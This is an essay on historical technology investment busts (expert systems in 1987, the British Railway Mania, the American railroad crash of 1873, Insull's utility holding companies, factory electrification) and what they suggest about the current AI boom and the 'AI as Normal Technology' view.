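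The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) cites an estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use in the 1990s. This is hard to reconcile with Phillips's "very few", unless companies had built many times that number and abandoned most of them, or began using most of the surviving systems after the crash. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Senator counted titles at a conference that began in 1989 and at first accepted only AI applications already in use. The word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles in 1989, 8 of 21 in 1991 and 1 of 17 in 1995. The samples are small, and developers may have changed the name before they changed the method, but reports of working expert systems did not stop in 1987.

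### A winter or a failed product line

Lisp machines did not survive as a product, and selling expert system shells without built-in knowledge proved a poor business. It is less clear whether AI as a whole had a winter. DARPA cut its funding by about a third, less than the half required for a winter, and much of the basic research money had returned by 1991. Corporate spending may have fallen further, but Phillips's rough series of industry revenue ends in 1990, so we can't tell from it how long any fall lasted.

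By the late 1990s the North American market for expert systems was about $250 million a year, according to the National Academies, more than three times Phillips's figure for 1985. The two estimates may not cover the same products, and neither is adjusted for inflation. The $250 million was about 70% of all commercial AI sales, which implies a total of about $360 million. Phillips puts the earlier industry at about $400 million, so the AI business, at least under that name, had not grown in roughly a decade.

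Research continued in several areas. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy, although processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Dragon Systems, which DARPA supported, demonstrated a 5,000-word system on a personal computer in 1990 and was selling a 23,000-word dictation program by 1997. DARPA canceled its main self-driving vehicle in 1988, but a successor from Carnegie Mellon later reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks. Other groups also kept working on neural networks through the 1990s.

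On this evidence, 1987 was mainly the failure of a product line, with a sharp but fairly short cut in one agency's research budget. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, likened the boom in AI startups to the dot-com boom, which would make 1987 a small bust rather than a winter. The case for a winter rests more on AI's reputation. Senator dates the winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s and describes researchers in such periods avoiding the term AI in their funding proposals. Phillips found that most financiers in the early 1990s avoided firms that used the term. In 1984, the researcher Drew McDermott had asked colleagues to imagine that within five years the startups would fail and everyone would hurriedly rename their projects. Much of that came true, but the renaming makes the field look smaller in the records than it was.

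### The case for 1987 as the precedent for language models

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, resemble expert systems in ways that the programs of 1974 did not. In a paper comparing the two booms for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Senator regards both technologies as ways of capturing human knowledge. Programmers wrote the knowledge in by hand in the 1980s, while a language model learns it from text, much of which nobody has checked. Both booms relied on special hardware, and one technique came to dominate each. The number of papers at the association's conference with language models in their titles rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

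Senator thinks the most obvious lesson of expert systems is that researchers should be careful about their claims. In his view, excitement in the 1980s overrode careful analysis of what the technology could do, and the resulting winter cut both research funding and commercial investment. He also wants developers to start from a business problem, whereas at the height of the 1980s boom they started from the technology and looked for problems to solve with it. He cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He expects language models to become one component among many in larger systems, as rules did. That would suit users well enough, but it could ruin companies whose investors had paid for something more ambitious.

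Fast-growing sales would not rule out a similar collapse, because customers can find a technology useful and still stop buying it from the firms that pioneered it. Symbolics' revenue was up 71% half a year before its first large loss, and XCON was saving DEC money throughout.

*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008), as summarized in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), gives three causes for the AI winter of the 1980s. First, the US government cut research funding in the 1970s, and the effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course. Second, AI researchers disowned expert systems once industry had made them work, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Third, AI hardware became cheap enough for almost anyone to own, which upset the existing order in research.

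The first cause is the weakest, because a delay of five to ten years from 1974 leads to 1979–1984, when the expert systems business was growing. The second helps explain why AI's reputation suffered more than its use, but disowning a product does not make its sales fall. The third closely fits the fate of Symbolics and is the most relevant to language models. If cheap, ordinary hardware became good enough to run them, companies that had spent heavily on special data centers could fail as Symbolics did. Use of AI could keep growing, so the result would be closer to a bust than a winter.

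The two booms differ most in scale. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, by the figure Senator cites, compared with about $1 billion in 1985, an increase of more than eighty times after inflation. The whole Lisp machine market was worth about $200 million in 1986, while Nvidia took in more than 500 times as much in a single quarter of 2026. This growth offers limited reassurance, because a larger investment boom can end in a larger fall, and Nvidia's sales depend on the companies building data centers. Symbolics likewise sold many of its machines to buyers caught up in the AI boom, some of whom, Phillips writes, did not know what to do with them.

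The wider use of current AI is a better reason to doubt that the 1987 collapse will repeat itself. Lisp machines and expert systems numbered in the thousands, and their owners needed specialists to get much out of them. More than a billion people have used current AI systems, most without any training, and Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organizations used AI for at least one function, though it does not measure how much they use it or what they would pay. Language models also cover thousands of subjects without anyone interviewing an expert on each. The need for those interviews was the main reason expert systems were confined to narrow jobs.

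Senator thinks a boom can end in success on the scale of the internet, in slow deflation as people learn what the technology is good for, or in disillusionment, which is how he believes the expert systems boom ended. For language models, he expects and hopes for slow deflation rather than a repeat of that disillusionment, though he does not rule out success on the scale of the internet.

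## Railway busts in Britain and the United States

Railways had far more paying customers than the AI industry did in 1987, but they still went through some of the largest investment busts on record. British railway shares began to fall in the autumn of 1845, and shareholders then spent several years paying for lines that would earn much less than they had hoped. American railroad building collapsed in the 1870s, when companies could no longer sell the bonds that paid for it. The railways' total business kept growing in both countries.

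### The Railway Mania

The first modern railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Parliament authorized about sixty more over the next decade, most of them promoted during a burst of speculation in 1836 and 1837. The boom collapsed, but the lines did well once they opened. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the boom a wildly speculative mania that still made money for investors.

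The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko thinks this success misled people in the 1840s. They had seen one crash prove premature, so they had a reason to ignore the next warnings. Established railways were also raising their dividends. Railway shares rose by 102% in the nearly three years to August 1845, according to *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010). The Times counted 1,238 new railway projects in 1845.

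Each project needed an Act of Parliament, because the company had to be able to force landowners to sell. The number of miles authorized is therefore a fair measure of serious speculation. Odlyzko (2010) reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that Parliament approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. In 1846 it passed 263 railway Acts and approved a record 4,538 miles, about twice the length of the network open two years earlier. It approved another 1,354 miles in 1847, but only 8 in 1850. Almost all the money came from private individuals, whereas governments elsewhere helped pay for railways.

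### Partly paid shares and calls

Investors could sign up for so many railways at once because they paid in installments. A buyer put down a small deposit, and when the company needed more money for construction, it issued a call, a demand for the next installment. A share's nominal value was the full sum its buyer was liable to pay, and its par value was the part paid so far. New companies' shares took 3.2 years on average to become fully paid.

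This arrangement multiplied gains and losses as borrowing does. Suppose an investor has paid a £5 deposit on a share with a nominal value of £50. If the market thinks a fully paid share will be worth £55, the partly paid one should trade at about £10, which is £55 minus the £45 still owed, and the investor has doubled the deposit. If the market thinks a fully paid share will be worth only £45, the partly paid one is worth roughly nothing, and the investor still owes £45. Campbell compared fully and partly paid shares in the same companies and found that market prices followed this rule for almost every pair, after a small adjustment for interest and dividends.

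In 1845, people who subscribed for shares in a new railway and sold them on the first day of trading more than doubled their money on average. Campbell estimates that they would have made only about 7% if they had paid the full price up front.

At the end of 1845 the London Stock Exchange listed 186 new railway companies, whose shares had a total nominal value of £158.0 million. Investors had paid in £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the 186 lines. Investors still owed £142 million, more than three times what the whole industry would spend in its busiest year.

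The calls came mostly between 1846 and 1848. Shareholders without spare cash sold shares in the company making the call or in other railways, which pushed prices down further. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that a company's shares did 9.7% worse than the market in the week of a call. Over the five weeks around the call the gap was only 4.7%, so part of the drop was probably a temporary effect of forced selling.

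Shareholders had some ways to avoid paying calls. A company had to give 21 days' notice of a call and could charge interest on late payments. After two months it could either sue the shareholder or start to confiscate the share. Companies had often preferred to confiscate, which saved legal costs, and one of them took back 8,000 of its 12,000 shares before it began its line.

A shareholder was better off defaulting whenever a call, the installment due on a share, was larger than the share would be worth after payment. Campbell found 24 such calls among those at least four months old. Shareholders left about 19% of the money due on them unpaid, compared with 8.5% on calls that were worth paying. Some of those who paid anyway may have feared a lawsuit or hoped that prices would recover.

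### Building after the crash

British railway shares lost 18% between mid-October and the end of November 1845, but investment in railways kept rising for two more years. It reached 5.7% of national income in 1846 and 6.7% in 1847, then fell to 4.7% in 1848. At the peak, the railways spent about £44 million a year, while the national government's budget was about £50 million. Even in 1850, the railways spent more than in any year before 1845.

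The best-known index of railway share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*. The size of the fall depends on the companies and dates chosen. At the end of 1849, shares in the London and North Western, where Charles Darwin had much of his railway money, were down about 55% from their peak. Shares in the York and North Midland, where the Brontë sisters had invested, had fallen 83%, from £120 to £20. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a broader daily index because the older ones leave out many of the new companies.

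Construction continued partly because the calls kept bringing in money. Finishing a line was also usually better than abandoning it. Suppose a railway costs £30,000 a mile and will earn £600 a mile each year after running costs, a return of 2%, which is too low to justify starting it. Once the company has spent £20,000 a mile, spending the remaining £10,000 brings in the whole £600, a return of 6%.

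British investors were bound to finish the lines they had begun, but not those that existed only on paper. Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorized, and in October 1848 several leading companies announced that they were dropping much of their planned construction.

The network still nearly tripled between 1845 and 1851. The table uses Odlyzko's figures for miles in service and revenue per mile. Multiplying the two gives the industry's approximate revenue.

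| Year | Miles in service | Miles added | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | 296 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 606 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 803 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 1,182 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 869 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 625 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 269 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

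Total revenue rose every year except 1849, when it dipped slightly, and ended 74% higher than in 1845. Revenue is an imperfect measure of traffic, which would have grown faster than revenue if fares were falling. The most new track opened in 1848, three years after share prices peaked.

### Why growing revenue did not save investors

The railways' revenue grew by 74% while their mileage grew by 172%, so each mile earned much less. Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. The lines cost 50% to 100% more, and most took in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Their annual revenue was therefore 2.5% to 5% of their cost, before paying for coal or wages. Government bonds yielded about 3% at the time with almost no risk.

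The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. Its promoters expected to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070. By the end of 1848 it had spent £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 it was still taking in only £687.

Dividends fell accordingly. Established railways had paid at most 7.2% a year on the money invested in them, and the prospectuses of 85 new railways promised an average of 7.9%. Campbell found that dividends on the new lines that were built peaked at 4.6% in 1849 and fell to 1.9% by the end of 1850. Dividends from the established companies fell too, because those companies had joined the expansion by building branches and buying other lines.

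Corruption can't explain much of the railways' overspending, because construction costs stayed just as high after the crash, when professional accountants began checking the books. Many histories nonetheless blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who stole from his shareholders and falsified accounts. Odlyzko thinks misleading accounts only hid the problem for a time. In one common trick, a company counted revenue from the finished part of a new branch but paid dividends only on its older shares, because shares issued for the branch earned none until the whole branch was open. This made the company look more profitable than it was.

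Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko argues that they had reliable ways to estimate demand and ignored them for years. Campbell replies that a new railway had to pay only about 5.2% to justify its share price at the peak, well below what the established lines were then paying. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner report that the shareholder records contain very few naive investors and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced people. Campbell's calculation shows that prices were reasonable if the old lines' profits were a guide to the new ones, but they were a bad guide because the first companies had taken the best routes and everyone was building at once.

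Investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost heavily, but the country got a network it still uses. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the popular view that Britain gained from the boom to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and found them much less positive. Odlyzko notes that planners could have designed a more efficient network. Investors also returned to railways, and another boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the 1840s had, according to Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*.

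### Jay Cooke and the Northern Pacific

The American stock market was small, and railroads paid for more than three quarters of construction with bonds, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. A company with disappointing profits can skip a dividend, but it has to pay interest on its bonds or face bankruptcy. Bondholders, unlike owners of partly paid shares, owed the company no more money, so a railroad that needed funds for the next hundred miles had to find new buyers for its bonds.

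The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and construction at its peak cost nearly 5% of national income. Around 1870, about a tenth of nonfarm workers were helping to expand the railroads, and the boom used about half the metal industry's output, according to Virginia Tech's *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*.

Jay Cooke was the best-known banker in the country, having sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. He promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast, but investors were becoming wary. Much of the new track ran through thinly populated states, some lines duplicated others, and barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends in the fall of 1872. The war between France and Prussia in 1870 had unsettled European investors,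 who had bought many American bonds. The Rothschilds would take railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have given.

By the beginning of 1873, Cooke had raised only $14 million, and the railroad had laid less than a third of its track. Cooke began lending it money from his own bank. Depositors could withdraw their money at any time, but the railroad could not repay the loans for years. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics recounts that one of Cooke's partners had already objected in the fall of 1872 that this was cruel to the depositors. On September 18, 1873, the largest New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days.

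Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, which covers 1866 to 2008, reports that defaults from 1873 to 1875 totaled 36% of the face value of the corporate bond market. That was much worse than any cluster of defaults in the Great Depression.

*Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, a series from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), shows the effect on construction. The freight figures in the table come from NBER's *Freight Ton-Miles, Thirteen Railroads for United States*. A ton-mile is one ton of goods carried one mile.

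| Year | Miles of railroad added | Freight on 13 railroads (billion ton-miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 4,615 | 4.22 |
| 1870 | 6,078 | 4.92 |
| 1871 | 7,379 | 5.57 |
| 1872 | 5,870 | 6.42 |
| 1873 | 4,097 | 7.48 |
| 1874 | 2,117 | 7.73 |
| 1875 | 1,711 | 7.84 |
| 1876 | 2,712 | 8.74 |
| 1877 | 2,274 | 8.75 |
| 1878 | 2,665 | 10.68 |
| 1879 | 4,809 | 13.07 |
| 1880 | 6,706 | 14.48 |
| 1881 | 9,846 | 16.06 |

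US railway building fell by 77% from 1871 to 1875 and did not pass its old peak until 1881. Ahamed says the 1873 crash set the network back by half a decade, which is about right if recovery means returning to the 1873 rate of building.

Railroad construction was falling well before the panic of September 1873, in both the quarterly and the annual figures. NBER's quarterly series, *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*, shows that companies laid 46% less track in the first half of 1873 than in the first half of 1872. The two series differ on 1872, which was a strong year in the quarterly figures but already a weaker one in the annual figures. Cooke's bank failed because investors had stopped buying railroad bonds, and its failure frightened off most of those who remained.

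Freight on the thirteen railroads grew every year, although growth slowed from 17% in 1873 to 3% in 1874 and 1% in 1875. By 1879 they were carrying 75% more than in 1873. Thirteen companies can't represent the whole industry, and a sample of companies with continuous records may favor the stronger ones. But the whole network also grew, from 66,237 miles in operation in 1873 to 82,146 in 1880, according to Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads*. Bankrupt railroads generally kept running trains because the track was worth more in use than as scrap.

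Engineers also kept improving the railroads. George Westinghouse patented the automatic air brake in 1872, and companies fitted it to passenger trains during the slump. This is only one invention, but it suggests that a shortage of money for new lines did not stop improvements to existing ones.

### How the two busts differed

Annual additions to the railway network fell by 77% in both countries, between 1848 and 1851 in Britain and between 1871 and 1875 in the United States. British shareholders had committed by contract to provide the money years in advance, so most of the collapse in construction came after the lines had opened. But American railroads had to keep selling bonds, so construction stopped with many lines unfinished. The Northern Pacific was not completed until 1883, ten years after Cooke's bank failed.

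The British system put most of the losses on individual shareholders, who had to keep sending money to companies they no longer believed in. A parliamentary committee named heavy railway investment among the causes of a wider commercial crisis in 1847. In the United States the losses reached bondholders and bank depositors, and then construction workers lost their jobs.

High spending after a fall in share prices is weak evidence that a boom is healthy. British railway investment peaked two years after share prices did, because companies were still spending money that investors had committed earlier. When a boom depends on new lending, spending gives an earlier warning, because construction slows as soon as lenders become less willing to lend.

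In both busts, the old lines were busy and profitable. Investors lost money because they had paid for new capacity expecting it to earn as much as the old, and revenue grew more slowly than the track. An industry can therefore be heading for a bust even while its sales grow quickly, if its capacity is growing faster.

American railroad building stayed below half of its 1871 level for five years, from 1874 to 1878, which would meet the funding condition for an AI winter. People don't call this bust a winter, though, because use of the railroads kept growing and the technology kept improving.

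### Ahamed's comparison with AI

Liaquat Ahamed, a former investment manager who won a Pulitzer Prize for a history of the Great Depression, published a book about the crash of 1873 in the summer of 2026. In an article for Fortune, he wrote that the American railroad boom may be "the most instructive parallel" to the AI boom. He bases the comparison on scale, competition and credit.

He expected technology companies to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, or 2–3% of national income. American railroad construction averaged about 2.5% through the 1870s and 1880s. The AI boom is large by this measure but still well below the American railroads' peak of nearly 5% and the British peak of 6.7%.

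Ahamed also argues that the winners stand to gain so much that each company has a reason to overspend, even if all of them can see that the industry is building too much. This has pushed companies that once paid for construction out of profits toward borrowing. He compares the effect of the Franco-Prussian War on European lenders with that of the 2026 war in the Middle East, which raised long-term interest rates and threatened a major source of capital. He thinks one AI startup running out of money could frighten investors as Cooke's failure did.

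Railroad building revived after 1873, and he expects the AI investment boom to last for decades despite any setback. On the podcast Keen On he advised listeners to "be optimistic about the boom, but don't buy the stock." His dates for the later railroad booms, 1881 and 1893, are doubtful. By miles added, construction peaked in 1882 and 1887, and 1893 was a poor year. These dates strengthen his point about repeated booms and busts, because the 1887 peak was the highest of all.

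The journalist Derek Thompson points out that the government backed the transcontinental railroads from the start with loans and land grants, while the richest private companies are paying for most of the AI boom. A company with large profits from other businesses does not have to shut down when bonds are hard to sell. This is a strong argument against expecting an exact repeat, though weaker for firms that rely on outside money. Part of Cooke's trouble was that the government would not guarantee the bonds, so he had to find private buyers.

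British railway lines in service were earning excellent dividends in 1845, and the trouble came from the lines still under construction. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, object that past busts followed building ahead of paying customers, which AI companies have so far not done. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They also calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to over the next two years. The required growth rate is the better guide to whether AI is repeating the railways' mistake, because the railways of 1845 would also have covered the cost of their lines in service.

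Reviewers have mostly criticized Ahamed's history rather than his comparison. Roderick Floud, in History Today's *‘1873’ by Liaquat Ahamed review*, denies that any great depression followed 1873 and says the United States had only a short slump while other countries kept growing. But he agrees that AI is a boom on its way to a bust. Ahamed blames the long fall in prices after 1873 on the decision to stop using silver as money. James (2026), in *When Globalization Unravels*, thinks the main cause was cheaper transport, as steamships brought down the price of food. Edwards (2026), in *The year the bubble burst*, accepts that the American recession was long and agrees with Ahamed that President Grant prolonged it by insisting on a return to gold.

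If government monetary policy lengthened the American slump, then the need to absorb excess construction explains only part of the ten years that railroad building took to pass its old peak. An AI bust could therefore be shorter if the central bank cut interest rates, or longer if inflation prevented it from doing so.

Edwards also notes that most of the railways built in that era are still in use, and expects data centers to remain after a bust too. The buildings and power connections probably would, but a half-finished data center left idle for a decade would need new chips. The Northern Pacific, by contrast, could wait that long for new investors and still use much of the track it had laid before 1873.

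## Electrification and the utility crash of the 1930s

American factories took about forty years to replace steam with electricity. Their productivity grew slowly for most of that time, then quickly in the 1920s. The crash that ruined many owners of electric companies came in the early 1930s, when the switch was nearly complete, so slow adoption by factories can't have caused it.

### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

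In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in 1990 with a short paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator), in which he argued that electricity had once been just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to HNN's summary of his argument, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

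The explanation lies in how steam-powered factories worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a single engine turning long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

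At first, manufacturers replaced only the engine. In 1895, one electric motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The motor let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the looms stayed where they were. Without such power, large factories often found steam cheaper.

Engineers next divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that one group could run while the others stood idle. Finally they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work and use lighter buildings, which no longer had to support heavy shafting. In a 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine concluded that electric drive saved only a little energy and that most of the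 gain came from reorganizing the factory.

David gave several reasons why this took so long. Owners were reluctant to scrap steam plants that still made money, electricity was expensive until utilities built large stations, and architects and engineers needed years of practice with the new layouts.

The table shows the horsepower of electric motors divided by total factory horsepower, based on Atack and Bateman's figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The productivity columns show Devine's figures, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

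| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 55% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 82% | 220 | 107 |

By 1939 electricity's share had reached 90%. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives slightly different estimates of 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930.

Electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, but output per hour had risen only 28% in the previous twenty years. It rose 72% in the next ten, a surge that began about 35 years after the first factory installed a motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also dates the surge to the years after the First World War and attributes it to factories designed around electricity.

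Electricity was probably not the only cause of the acceleration in the 1920s. David calculated that the growth of motor capacity could account statistically for about half of it. Devine's report also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's explanation, the spread of large companies run by salaried managers. Electric motors made it easier to reorganize a factory, but Ford reorganized a whole supply chain. In the early 1920s Henry Ford took control of mines, shipping and glassmaking as well as car assembly, and cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

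### How holding companies multiplied debt

Factories were valuable customers for electric utilities because they used power during the day, while demand for lighting came at night, so the same generators could serve both. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for nearly two thirds of their motor capacity, but by 1929 they bought the electricity for about two thirds of it.

Utilities needed a lot of money to build power stations and lines. A holding company, which owns shares in other companies, could raise money more cheaply than a small-town utility and could share engineers among dozens of towns. But promoters also set up holding companies to own other holding companies, and each layer took on debt.

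Suppose an operating company, which runs the power stations, has $100 million of assets, funded by $60 million of bonds and $40 million of shares. Holding company A buys all the shares, raising half the price by issuing bonds and half by issuing shares. Holding company B then buys all of A's shares and raises the money in the same way. B's shareholders have put in only $10 million, and the three companies together owe $90 million.

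If the bonds all pay 6% and the operating company earns $7 million a year before interest, the money passes upward like this:

| | Normal year | Earnings down 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company's earnings | $7.00 million | $5.25 million |
| Left after its own interest | $3.40 million | $1.65 million |
| Left after A's interest | $2.20 million | $0.45 million |
| Left after B's interest | $1.60 million | −$0.15 million |

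In a normal year B's shareholders earn 16% on their money from assets that return only 7%. When earnings fall by a quarter, B can't pay its bondholders in full, although the operating company still earns nearly one and a half times the interest it owes. A 10% fall in the value of the power stations would also wipe out B's shareholders' entire investment. Layering also concentrates control, because anyone who owns just over half of B's shares, a stake worth about $5 million, can run the whole $100 million system.

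### The fall of Samuel Insull

Samuel Insull was Thomas Edison's private secretary before taking over a small Chicago electric company in 1892. He made it one of the largest in the world by cutting prices to attract customers who would keep his generators running all day. In 1912 he formed Middle West Utilities, a holding company for smaller utilities, and by the late 1920s his group operated in more than thirty states.

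Insull worried that outsiders would buy control of the group, so in 1928 and 1929 he added two investment companies at the top, Insull Utility Investments and Corporation Securities, to hold large blocks of shares in the companies below. In 1930 the two investment companies bought out a rival investor, Cyrus Eaton, for about $56 million, most of it borrowed.

The investment companies had pledged shares in the group as security for their loans. As share prices fell, the banks demanded more shares, until they held nearly everything the two companies owned. In April 1932 the banks refused to lend more, and a court put Middle West and both investment companies into receivership, under outside control. Insull resigned that summer and left for Europe. American authorities brought him back in 1934 to face fraud charges, but juries acquitted him.

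Insull's main operating companies in Chicago survived. They had customers and steady income, while the holding companies that owned them depended on dividends and the market value of shares. The 1873 railroad crash had also begun when lenders stopped providing money, but it left lines half-built, whereas Insull's power stations were already running.

Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get its approval to issue new securities, and they could no longer borrow from the utilities they owned. The Act generally limited each group to one connected electric system, with at most two layers of holding companies above the operating companies. The two-layer example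 above would have met the limit on layers, but the commission could have refused to approve its bonds. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

### Electricity use after the crash

Electricity use fell relatively little for such a severe depression, according to the US Census Bureau's historical statistics. Utilities generated 92 billion kilowatt-hours in 1929 and 79 billion in 1932, a drop of 14%. Output passed its 1929 level in 1935 and reached 142 billion in 1940, 54% higher than in 1929.

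New connections stalled for longer. About 68% of American homes had electricity in both 1930 and 1935, and 79% had it by 1940. The share of farms with electricity grew most, from 10% in 1930 to 33% in 1940, largely because the federal Rural Electrification Administration began lending money in 1935 for rural lines that private companies had mostly considered unprofitable. Homes that already had power also used more of it, as prices fell and families bought refrigerators and other appliances.

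Investment fell far more than electricity use. Private electric companies spent about $919 million on construction in 1930 and $129 million in 1933, a drop of 86%. Spending stayed below half its 1930 level for several years and had not fully recovered by 1940. Utilities blamed the 1935 Act and competition from government power projects for discouraging investors. These may help explain the weak recovery, but the steepest fall in spending came before both of them.

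The utilities could supply more power because they had built so much capacity in the 1920s. They used their plants much more heavily between 1930 and 1940, when their output grew by 56% and their generating capacity by 23%. Factories increased the total horsepower of their electric motors by about a third between 1929 and 1939. Judged by funding alone, the crash was deep and long enough to count as a winter, but customers kept finding more uses for electricity.

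### Alexander Field on the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks technical progress was also unusually fast. In a 2003 article, "The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century", he measured total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Its growth is roughly

growth in output − (labor's share × growth in labor) − (capital's share × growth in capital).

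Field found that total factor productivity in the private nonfarm economy grew by 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% from 1919 to 1929 and 1.9% from 1948 to 1973. He attributed much of this growth to industrial research laboratories and to new highways, which made trucking far more efficient. Companies employed about 11,000 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940. The number had risen even between 1927 and 1933, through the worst of the slump.

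Devine's manufacturing figures partly support this account. Between 1929 and 1937, factory output rose 3% while hours worked fell 12% and capital fell 15%. If labor is weighted at 70% and capital at 30%, total factor productivity rose about 2% a year. The same calculation gives about 5% a year for the 1920s, so manufacturing alone could not have made productivity grow faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Field recognized this, and his argument depends on transportation, retailing and other industries catching up.

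Critics object to Field's dates because the United States was already producing for the war in 1941, his final year, which could have made productivity look higher. Field replied that unemployment was still nearly 10%, and that productivity tends to look lower when factories have unused capacity. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), placed the fastest growth in the 1940s. Other economic historians got lower figures for the 1930s after allowing for a better-educated workforce, and found gains in too many industries to attribute them mainly to electricity.

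Productivity can also rise without any invention if a depression closes the least efficient factories first. Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff found that this happened among car plants. Even real improvements may come from wider use of old inventions, such as trucks, instead of new research. The growth in research staff is therefore better evidence than productivity that technology kept advancing. Field's claim that the 1930s were the century's best decade for technological progress is doubtful, but his critics mostly dispute how fast progress was, and none of these objections suggests that it stopped.

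### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread much as electricity did. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI is a tool people can control and that it will affect the economy through the same slow steps as earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

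Researchers first invent better methods, and companies turn those methods into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. Because each step can only happen so fast, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is roughly where the Taftville mill was in 1895.

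This is a forecast about use, and it does not require AI research to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because they expect gradual effects even if AI improves rapidly. They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new AI feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their example of a slow institution was air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost.

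Their more recent statements keep this argument but give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 guide, they said they rarely discussed it because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the AI system. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is right unless there is a break with the past, perhaps through self-improvement, but he doubted that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement, among other things. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will limit how fast society changes.

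Others think AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. Nagel (2026), the president of Germany's central bank, said AI was apparently being adopted faster than any previous general-purpose technology because it uses existing digital infrastructure and speeds up innovation itself. But he noted that German firms were increasing their use only moderately and that many still seemed to be experimenting. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, made a similar point about the United States, where 40% of adults used generative AI but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

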